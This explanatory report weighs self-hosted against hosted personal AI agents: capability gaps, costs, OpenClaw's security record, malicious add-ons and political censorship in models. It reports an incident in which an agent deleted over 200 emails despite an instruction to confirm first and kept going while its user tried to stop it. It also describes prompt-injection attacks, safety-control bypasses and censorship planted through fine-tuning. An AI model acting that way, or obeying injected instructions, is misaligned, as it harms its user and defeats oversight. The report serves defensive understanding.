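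The table shows these ceilings for 4-bit weights. It assumes a phone with 12 GB of memory and 70 GB/s of bandwidth, a laptop with 32 GB and 120 GB/s, and a graphics card like Nvidia's RTX 5090, with 32 GB and about 1,800 GB/s.

| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Phone | Laptop | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | 4 GB | 4 GB | 18 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s | 450 tokens/s |
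| 31 billion, dense | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB | Doesn't fit | 8 tokens/s | 116 tokens/s |
| 35 billion, 3 billion used per token | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | Doesn't fit | 80 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| 744 billion, 40 billion used per token | 372 GB | 20 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

Real speeds are lower, sometimes much lower, but the ceilings show why mixture-of-experts models suit laptops. If an errand takes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and tool requests, the laptop needs nearly eleven minutes with the dense 31-billion model and about one minute with the mixture-of-experts model. The laptop also needs time to read the input. At 500 tokens a second, a 50,000-token conversation takes 100 seconds, although the software can reuse its earlier work on the parts that haven't changed.

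The last row is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Osman (2026) says in *The Desktop Frontier* that it runs on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. Osman's company helps people run AI locally, so he has an interest in making this sound easy. Kimi K3, a rival from Moonshot AI, is too large to run locally in practice, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Hardly any household could run either model, although anyone may download them.

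### Two gaps

The capability gap is therefore larger for models small enough to run at home than for the best open-weight model of any size, and a fully local agent is subject to the larger gap.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the first gap, between the best open-weight and hosted models, in May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day since January, it found the last date on which the leading hosted model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the hosted one.

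*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

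In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. Qwen3 30B, which Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's main index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. GPT-5 came out about a week after Qwen3 30B and scored 69.

Epoch's scores from May 2026 allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April 2025, ten months before Qwen 3.5 Flash came out. The best hosted model in May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159, so the home-sized model trailed it by 14 points, compared with 8 for open models of any size. This is only one model, and Epoch's interval for its score runs from 141 to 151, but there is no sign in these scores that the gap for home hardware has closed since 2025.

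Both estimates probably understate the gap, partly because they leave out models the leading companies have built but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and estimates that the delay for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 114 days. Adding 114 days to Epoch's four months would give a gap of nearly eight months. But open developers also have delays, and RedMonk found that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing. Someone choosing an agent can't subscribe to an unreleased model, so unreleased models matter more for comparing companies than for comparing products.

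Open models do better on tests whose questions are public, because developers can train on similar ones. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and recorded when the first hosted model and the first open model passed each score. Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. Its authors suspect the gap is larger still on real work, but say it might also be smaller than measured, because outside companies that host open models for testing sometimes run them badly.

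### Agents have to get many steps right

Small models look especially good on question-answering tests. Hunyuan 4B, a Tencent model in Epoch's 2025 data, would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits, small enough to fit on a phone. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a very hard multiple-choice science test, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the best hosted models less than a year earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice test, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, and the gap between these results looks like an example. Osman's claim that an iPhone can now match GPT-4o may be true of some tests and false of others, and he doesn't name the model or the test.

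An agent also has to get a long series of steps right. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 30-step task 86% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so only 55% of the time. So a difference in accuracy that is barely noticeable in answers to single questions can determine whether an agent is useful.

The research group METR measures an agent's capability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis notes that Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter open model from late 2025, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 58 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hosted model from about nine months earlier. People who hand over their errands to an agent probably care more about the 80% figure.

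Other results for agents depend heavily on the test:

- Cloutier and colleagues used four tests of coding, web research and banking work. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six.
- On the Vals Index, another test built around agents' work, Claude Opus 5 led and Kimi K3 came tenth, @IT reports.
- In computer security, the best open model was six to seven months behind, as Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
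- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

Cloutier and colleagues think open models now catch up twice as fast with each new generation, whereas the LessWrong analysis finds that the gap has widened since January 2025. The two analyses measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues count the months until an open model matches the *first* hosted models of a new kind, and by then the leading hosted models have improved. They also say Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work.

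The open models in these tests are all far too big for a gaming card. Evidence about home-sized agents is thinner and comes mostly from enthusiasts. Osman says that no local model worked properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025. Even the smaller version of that model needed four RTX 3090s, gaming cards from 2020. He now runs more capable models, with 27 billion parameters, on a single RTX 3090. Another commenter on LessWrong has both Claude Opus 4.6 and one of these 27-billion-parameter models, and sometimes chooses the small one for coding. It needs close supervision, which keeps the commenter familiar with the code, but it still does much of the boring work. Staying this involved helps a programmer, but not someone who wants an agent so they can think less about travel bookings.

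Osman predicts that by late 2027 a model running on a single 32 GB graphics card will match GLM-5.2. He relies on a study of 51 open models that found the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, four halvings over 14 months would reduce the parameters needed to match GLM-5.2 from 744 billion to about 47 billion, or 23 GB at 4 bits, which is consistent with his date. But the study used tests of knowledge, math and short programs, and the same rate may not hold for long agent tasks.

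Osman's forecast would also leave home users well behind hosted models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a hosted model from March 2026. If Osman is right, someone with a 32 GB card at the end of 2027 will be running the equivalent of a hosted model about 20 months old.

The hosted leaders may also be pulling away from open models of every size. In April, the best open models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the main index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By late November, the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so part of the increase comes from the new scale. Tom's Hardware expects the lag of Chinese models to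 reach nine months, because they have less access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train on their models' answers. These scores are only a rough guide to how well an agent will run errands, because the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests, mostly in English text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

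### What it costs

The RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, and Epoch priced it at under $2,500 that August. Buyers in 2026 should expect to pay at least those prices. Memory makers have moved production toward chips for AI data centers, leaving less for everyone else, and in December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The shortage particularly affects local AI because its buyers mostly need memory. Osman says that even the RTX 3090, which cost $1,499 new in 2020, now sells for more than that.

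The next table compares monthly costs for someone who uses an agent two hours a day. It spreads the hardware cost over three years and assumes electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour and rented graphics cards at $2 an hour each. The per-task row assumes ten tasks a day at $0.32 each, the price that Artificial Analysis (2026) measured for GLM-5.2 in July. The test tasks are probably harder than most errands.

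| Arrangement | Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a hosted agent | A leading hosted model | About $20 |
| Gaming card the user already owns | Up to about 31 billion parameters | About $6 for electricity |
| New RTX 5090 at $2,500 | The same | About $75 |
| GLM-5.2 on another company's servers, paid by task | 744 billion parameters | About $96 |
| Two Mac Studios at $30,000, as OpenClaw recommends | Large open models | About $833, plus electricity |
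| Rented server with eight cards | 744 billion parameters | About $960 |

A subscriber to a hosted agent pays less than the buyer of a new graphics card and gets a better model. Hosted services are cheap partly because many customers share each machine, while a card at home sits idle for most of the day. The services may also be selling below cost. Osman expects those subsidies to end, which would make owning hardware look better, but he advises people on running their own models. For now, cost is a good reason to run models locally only if the user already has a gaming computer.

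Renting a server avoids the memory limit and lets the user choose the model and software, but the user has to trust the server's owner. Paying per task is much cheaper, but the company running the model receives every request.

### Sending out the hard parts

Many users will want a small model at home and a stronger one elsewhere. In the simplest version, called a router, the local model handles easy jobs, such as sorting mail, and passes difficult ones to a hosted model.

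A local agent needs a way to decide which jobs to send to an outside model. The user can set rules, for example that anything involving medical records stays on their own hardware. The software can also send a job out after the local model has failed at it, or the local model can rate the difficulty itself. Self-rating is least reliable where it matters most, because a small model that misreads a rental contract may also rate it as easy.

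A router sends some decisions back to a company's model, and they are likely to be the complicated and expensive ones. The local model can check that the chosen phone plan stays within budget, but it can't tell whether a better plan exists without redoing the work it sent out.

In the split design from Zhang and colleagues, the cloud searches and the device chooses, which keeps more of the decision on the user's hardware. Before any step it can't undo, the agent rechecks the user's limits and asks for confirmation if the action is sensitive. The design gives the user more control than a router does, but the small model has to do more, since it must understand the request, plan the steps and compare the results.

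The two designs also differ in what leaves the device. A basic router may forward the whole conversation, including the personal notes that OpenClaw adds to every turn. Zhang and colleagues would send much less. A flight request could include just the cities, dates, maximum price and need for wheelchair access, without the calendar or the email that explains the trip. Even a short request can reveal a lot, since regular flights to a city with a well-known cancer hospital suggest a reason for traveling. The cloud service in Zhang and colleagues' design can also ask follow-up questions when a request is unclear, and each answer reveals a little more.

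### When a weaker agent serves its user worse

Suppose a person gives an agent 200 errands a year. A local agent fails at 10% of them and a hosted agent at 4%, so the local one fails 12 more times. If each failure costs the user $10 in time or money, the local agent costs an extra $120 a year. Suppose also that the hosted agent steers 10 of the errands toward its operator's partners. The two agents serve the user equally well if each steered errand costs the user $12. The hosted agent is better by $70 a year if steering costs $5 an errand, and the local agent is better by $180 if it costs $30, as in the phone-plan example.

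The weaker agent serves its user worse when its extra failures do more total harm than the stronger agent's steering. Nobody has good figures for real agents. Users tend to notice failures, such as a booking that never went through, and can stop giving the agent that kind of job, but they rarely notice steering. That favors the weaker agent more than the totals alone do. But the harm from failures varies much more than the harm from steering, and one wrongly canceled insurance policy could wipe out years of savings on commissions.

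RedMonk argues that a model's exact rank matters less than whether it is good enough to be useful. It takes the leading hosted models of November 2025 as a rough standard and thinks that open models reached it between April and July 2026. Once a local model can sort mail reliably, a better hosted model adds too little to justify showing a company all of the user's mail. But the standard can rise when the agent has to deal with other people's agents. A local agent that bargains well today may do badly once sellers use much stronger ones.

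Larger models were more faithful to their users on a test called SovereignPA-Bench, so the choice is not simply between a weak, faithful agent and a strong, disloyal one. A small model can fail its user by forgetting an instruction halfway through a task, even when nobody gains from the failure.

Mail and calendars suit a local agent well because the work is fairly easy and the data are private. Choosing health insurance is much harder, because the commissions can be large and a small model could easily misread the policy. A buyer might do better to ask agents from two competing companies, read the clauses on which the agents disagree, and decide for themselves.

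## What security and upkeep does the user take on?

A local model may be good enough to sort someone's mail, but whoever runs it also has to keep strangers out of that mail. When a company hosts an agent, its security staff do this work. A person who self-hosts takes on at least seven security and upkeep jobs.

| Job | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Updates | Install new versions of the agent software, the operating system and any program that runs a local model |
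| Passwords and keys | Store them safely, limit what each one opens, and replace any that leak |
| Network exposure | Make the agent reachable from their own phone but not from strangers' computers |
| Add-ons | Decide whether a stranger's code or instructions are safe to install |
| Backups | Keep copies of the agent's memory and of any mail or files it can change |
| Monitoring | Check the logs for actions nobody asked for |
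| Recovery | Stop the agent, change the passwords and undo whatever they can |

Running a home server involves similar chores, but an agent usually holds more that is worth stealing. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), programs like OpenClaw need keys for paid models, logins for the user's accounts, and access to local files and outside plug-ins, and some people already let them control smart homes and trade stocks.

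### Why an agent is harder to secure than a file server

Unlike a home file server, which stores private documents without acting on their contents, an agent reads documents to work out what to do next. The model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the email it has just opened as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by putting text in a web page, message or tool result that the agent mistakes for instructions.

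A person might ask their agent to summarize their mail when one email contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's bank statements. Models often ignore such instructions, but not always, and the sender can email thousands of people at little cost.

Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to read strangers' text, see private data and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities limits the harm. An agent that can't send anything can't leak its user's bank statements, although it could still delete them. But an assistant that answers mail needs all three abilities.

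### OpenClaw's published flaws

OpenClaw has the longest public security record of any self-hosted agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) filed against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The largest group, 121, concerned the gateway and included 7 critical flaws and 47 of high severity. Another 119 concerned the connections to chat apps, where OpenClaw often recognized permitted senders by details they could change. Another 77 concerned ways to bypass the filter that decides which commands the agent may run.

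Only 11 of the advisories concerned the text the model reads, where prompt injection happens. This count probably understates the problem, because an advisory normally describes a bug that a developer can fix, and nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

The total had reached 602 by mid-May, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted only advisories that GitHub's staff had reviewed. By September 23, OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the year's 10,492 reviewed advisories, more than any other project.

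These numbers partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that OpenClaw became famous before it had a mature process for handling reports. A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that OpenClaw fixed all the actionable ones. OpenClaw's users benefited from this audit, which was part of an initiative by OpenAI, a company that sells a competing agent.

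Still, half an hour of upkeep a month was far too little for the pace of advisories. The 470 advisories came out over 75 days, or about six a day. If each fix came out with its advisory, someone who updated monthly would, on average, have been 15 days behind and had about 94 published flaws unfixed. Many would have been harmless, for instance because they affected a chat app the person didn't use, but working out which would have taken longer than updating.

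### Installations that strangers can reach

OpenClaw's gateway ideally accepts connections only from the user's own machine, but people who want to reach it from elsewhere sometimes open it to the whole internet. Security companies count these exposed installations by contacting public IP addresses and looking for a recognizable reply.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page and found 21,639 installations on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required an access token. In early February another company, SecurityScorecard, found 40,214 installations by matching icons and certificates. It judged that attackers could remotely take over 12,812 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

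It is unclear whether exposure then fell. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 installations in Censys's data for March 31 and concluded that exposure had halved since February, when SecurityScorecard reported 135,000. But the two companies used different methods. Censys's own counts tripled between January and March, although its search also changed. *ASTELD* repeats a much higher figure of more than 500,000. Of 1,487 machines that were announcing the agent, the security company Modat could reach the control page on only 88.

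About half of the installations in the March count were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, so many were on rented machines rather than home computers. Users still had to secure them.

SecurityScorecard blamed OpenClaw's default settings, which Techzine describes as accepting connections from any network. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026), a third party's check of the code, found instead that only the Docker version did this. The ordinary version accepted connections only from its own machine and would not start on a wider network without a password.

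Agents kept off the public internet were also vulnerable. One flaw in OpenClaw let a malicious web page, opened in the user's ordinary browser, take over an agent on the same computer and turn off its safety controls. OpenClaw released a fix on January 29, before the flaw became public on February 3, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread attacks.

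A fix protects only the people who install it. OpenClaw has changed its name more than once, and each name had its own icon, so older installations are easy to identify. When SecurityScorecard published its report on February 9, 78% of the exposed installations still carried an older name, although the renamed version with the fix had been out for eleven days. Eleven days isn't long, and people who leave a control page open are probably worse than average at updating. But longer-term evidence shows a similar pattern. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models at home, for a year. The most common version was a release from 2024, and it was still among the top three in each of the last five months.

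### Malicious add-ons

The skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons, are mostly written instructions that the agent follows. The agent treats an installed skill as a trusted source of instructions, so a malicious skill can misdirect the agent without a prompt injection.

In late January the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By February 5 another company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this was easy because publishing took one text file and an account more than a week old. The malicious skills stole model keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

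Malicious skills look rare elsewhere. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious by their behavior, or about one in 600, compared with Koi's one in eight. Koi looked at one registry during a campaign, and the other study required stronger proof. Neither figure is the probability that a particular skill is malicious.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined the information a careful user could use to judge a skill. ClawHub had 65,175 skills in June, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text they could read, 85% showed signs of needing a sensitive power, such as running commands or using the network. ClawHub displays the results of three automatic scanners, but they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three checked.

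A clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. To compare the scanners' reliability, two reviewers with security experience judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These concerns did not prove malice, and the rates may not hold for the whole registry because the sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly.

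A useful warning sign is a skill that requires the user or agent to install something else first. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% did this while offering an innocent-looking task.

### A deleted inbox

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment and safety research at Meta, let OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails while she messaged it to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes (IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

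The agent had done well on Yue's small test inbox. She thinks her real inbox was so large that the conversation outgrew what the model could take in. OpenClaw then summarized the earlier part and probably lost her instruction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026). Nobody seems to have confirmed her explanation independently.

If she is right, the mistake was relying on a sentence in the conversation as a safety control. The model could lose or ignore that sentence, but software that required a click before deleting anything would still have stopped it. Afterward the agent saved a rule against bulk changes to email without approval, which is harder to lose than a chat message but still works only if the model follows it. People who use local models may face the same problem sooner, because home hardware holds shorter conversations.

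Yue works in AI safety, so ordinary users can hardly expect to do better. Running the agent on her own machine did help in one way, because she could stop it without asking a company.

### Banks and governments keep it out

On March 11, Bloomberg reported that notices had warned Chinese agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The ban extended to some employees' personal phones if they used the company's network (The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026)). Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

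At about the same time, China's national vulnerability database published security guidelines, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance (Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*). None of this banned private use, and the city governments of Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidizing companies that built on OpenClaw. Meta had already barred its employees from using the program in February, TechBriefly reports, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon did the same. These organizations have security departments and decided that the program was too risky for their own computers, but a person at home has to make that decision alone.

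### Are hosted agents safer, and who pays when they fail?

Hosted agents are vulnerable to prompt injection too. In 2025 Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed this on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers were affected. Hosting also puts many people's data in one place. In March 2023 a bug at OpenAI may have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period to other users.

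A big provider attracts skilled attackers, because one success can expose millions of people. But individuals attract attention too, because scanning the internet takes little effort. On March 31, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing the port that OpenClaw normally uses, about a third of them classed as malicious. Other programs also use that port.

Companies can fix flaws on their own servers without announcing them, so OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories don't prove that hosted agents are safer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) says that companies often base their agents on open-source projects such as OpenClaw, or copy the code, so hosted agents may share some of OpenClaw's flaws. There seems to be no published study that tests hosted and self-hosted agents against the same attacks. The clearest advantage of hosting is that one company can update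 everyone on the same day. For people who wouldn't keep up with updates themselves, that probably outweighs the danger of sharing a target with many other users.

Users bear much of the loss whether they run an agent themselves or use a hosted one, because compensation can't make leaked email private again. But a hosting company has a reputation to protect, and regulators and courts can sometimes make it pay, even if its terms limit its liability. OpenClaw's license, like most open-source licenses, disclaims liability, and the anonymous publisher of a malicious skill is unlikely to pay anyone. Banks may cover some thefts. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but it is less clear that a charge is unauthorized if the user gave the card to an agent that someone then tricked. Leaks can also harm friends and colleagues whose messages are in the user's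 inbox.

### What one person can do about it

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collects 543 pieces of security advice from OpenClaw discussions on Reddit. It sorts the advice into seven groups, including isolation, human approval and giving the agent as little access as possible. It does not test whether any of the advice works, but other sources provide evidence on whether some of it does.

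**Limited access.** The user can give the agent its own mailbox and forward only the messages it needs, so a hijacked agent can leak only those. Credentials are especially vulnerable. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), 113 of 205 attacks (55%) on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, succeeded, but attempts to get at credentials succeeded 86% of the time. Limiting the agent's tools also helps. In AgentDojo, a 2024 test led by researchers at ETH Zurich, prompt injections worked on GPT-4o more than half the time, but only about 7% of the time when the agent had to pick the tools it needed before reading any outside text. This doesn't help when the task needs the same tool as the attack, as with an agent that answers mail.

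A prepaid card with $100 on it caps the loss from an agent's bad purchases at $100, but it doesn't protect the user's data.

**Sandboxing.** A sandbox confines a program to one part of the computer. The strength of OpenClaw's sandbox depended on each user's settings, and Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 advisories about the sandbox. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 added a new sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and that version 2.0 stores secrets unencrypted. Running the agent on a separate computer isolates it more strongly. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing an email account it has permission to use.

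**Approval steps** work best when the software enforces them and they cover only actions that are hard to undo, such as paying, deleting or sending to a new address. If the agent asks thirty times a day, most people will start approving without reading the requests.

Backups would have helped Yue more than any of these, provided the agent couldn't delete them too.

### Can a compromised agent be loyal?

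If an agent forwards its user's bank statements because of instructions in a stranger's email, it acts for the stranger against the user. This is disloyal, even if the user chose every part of the agent and nobody designed it to betray anyone. During the attack, the stranger controls what the agent does, although the user owns the machine.

Yue's agent wasn't disloyal, because nobody gained from the deleted emails. It made a mistake, like the bot that paid $31 for eggs.

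An agent with known flaws that nobody has attacked yet falls between the two. It may serve its user perfectly for years, just as a company's agent may never take a kickback, but in both cases the user is relying on someone else not to take advantage. Self-hosting replaces trust in one company with trust that no stranger will get in, which is an improvement only for people who keep up with security and maintenance.

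## What values and biases stay in a model after it is downloaded?

Someone who secures their agent and runs its model at home shuts out strangers and the hosting company, but the model still has whatever leanings its training gave it. Researchers have tried to measure these leanings, mostly in politics and sometimes in shopping.

### How preferences get into the weights

Riedl and Desai describe how developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly web pages and books, and picks up the views and habits common in it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on prompts paired with the answers they prefer. Finally, a second program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. That program is either trained on people's judgments or is an AI model acting as a judge. Some developers write rules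 for the AI judge, such as the list of principles Anthropic calls a constitution.

Preferences can enter a model at any stage of its development, sometimes by accident. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese company DeepSeek says that the web pages it used to pretrain its V3 model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have picked up some of those models' habits.

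Governments can also shape training. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that China's 2023 rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These categories are broad. The research group China Media Project found that a Chinese safety standard's sample test questions place efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity".

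Adding a political leaning takes very little data. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. It then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and the censorship spread to other sensitive topics. The model's math and science scores hardly dropped, so someone who checked only benchmarks would have missed the change, even though nobody had tried to hide it behind a trigger.

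### Filters that stay on the company's servers

A hosted service can add separate software that checks prompts and answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, distinguishes these system-level safeguards from those trained into the model. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, partly because the maker's service might have behaved differently.

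A downloaded model can be much less censored than the same model on its official website. Naseh and colleagues put 10,030 politically sensitive questions about China to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model that needs about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits. The downloaded model clearly refused only 13 of them, while the website version was much stricter.

Researchers who test a model through a company's servers can therefore mistake a filter for a trait of the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, and none by other models. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models that refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. The paper attributes refusals to the combination of a model and the route used to reach it.

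### Political censorship in Chinese models

Unlike QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had censorship in its weights. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive questions it skipped this step and either recited a standard statement favorable to China or refused.

To find such questions, Naseh and colleagues collected prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they had kept only censored questions, they couldn't use this set to measure how often R1 censors, so they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% on another 20. It censored two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960.

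The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects, including 1,965 that had been censored or deleted from the Chinese internet. A personal agent that used R1 could therefore summarize the news fairly, then repeat the Chinese government's line when its user asked a follow-up question.

R1 has 671 billion parameters, so hardly anyone can run it at home. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama and trained on R1's answers. These censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. DeepSeek-V3, the general model behind R1, censored 13.4%, although the researchers reached it through Microsoft's servers.

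CAISI's September 2025 evaluation used a milder measure, the share of misleading Chinese government narratives that a model repeated. The test had 190 questions, according to the technology news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, in total, three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The American officials who published the evaluation described it as a comparison with "adversary AI". The test covered only Chinese narratives, so it can't show whether the American models repeat the US government's.

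In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a larger set of questions. The model repeated about 26% of the narratives when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Newer models differ widely. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. The table gives the share of requests for which each open-weight model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

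| Model | Maker's country | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 91% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B | United States | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% |

Quelle and colleagues reached all the models through an online service, so part of the drop could disappear when the models run locally. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of Kimi's 200 prompts about China. If Kimi had answered all 55, its rate would have risen from 24% to about 52%, still far below its 88% on harmless claims. The rest of the drop came from the model or from a filter that the researchers couldn't see.

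GLM 5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can release a model with little of this censorship. It dropped seven points, while OpenAI's models dropped 12 to 18, perhaps just because they are more cautious about accusations than about sports.

In a more precise test, Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented town. The Chinese models refused the requests about China substantially more often. They were also more likely to refuse requests for help organizing people than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organizing supported the government.

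It is less certain that Chinese models refuse political requests in general more than American ones do. The first estimate of this extra political gap was 18 percentage points, but it wasn't statistically significant, and it vanished without GPT-4o and Gemini in the American group.

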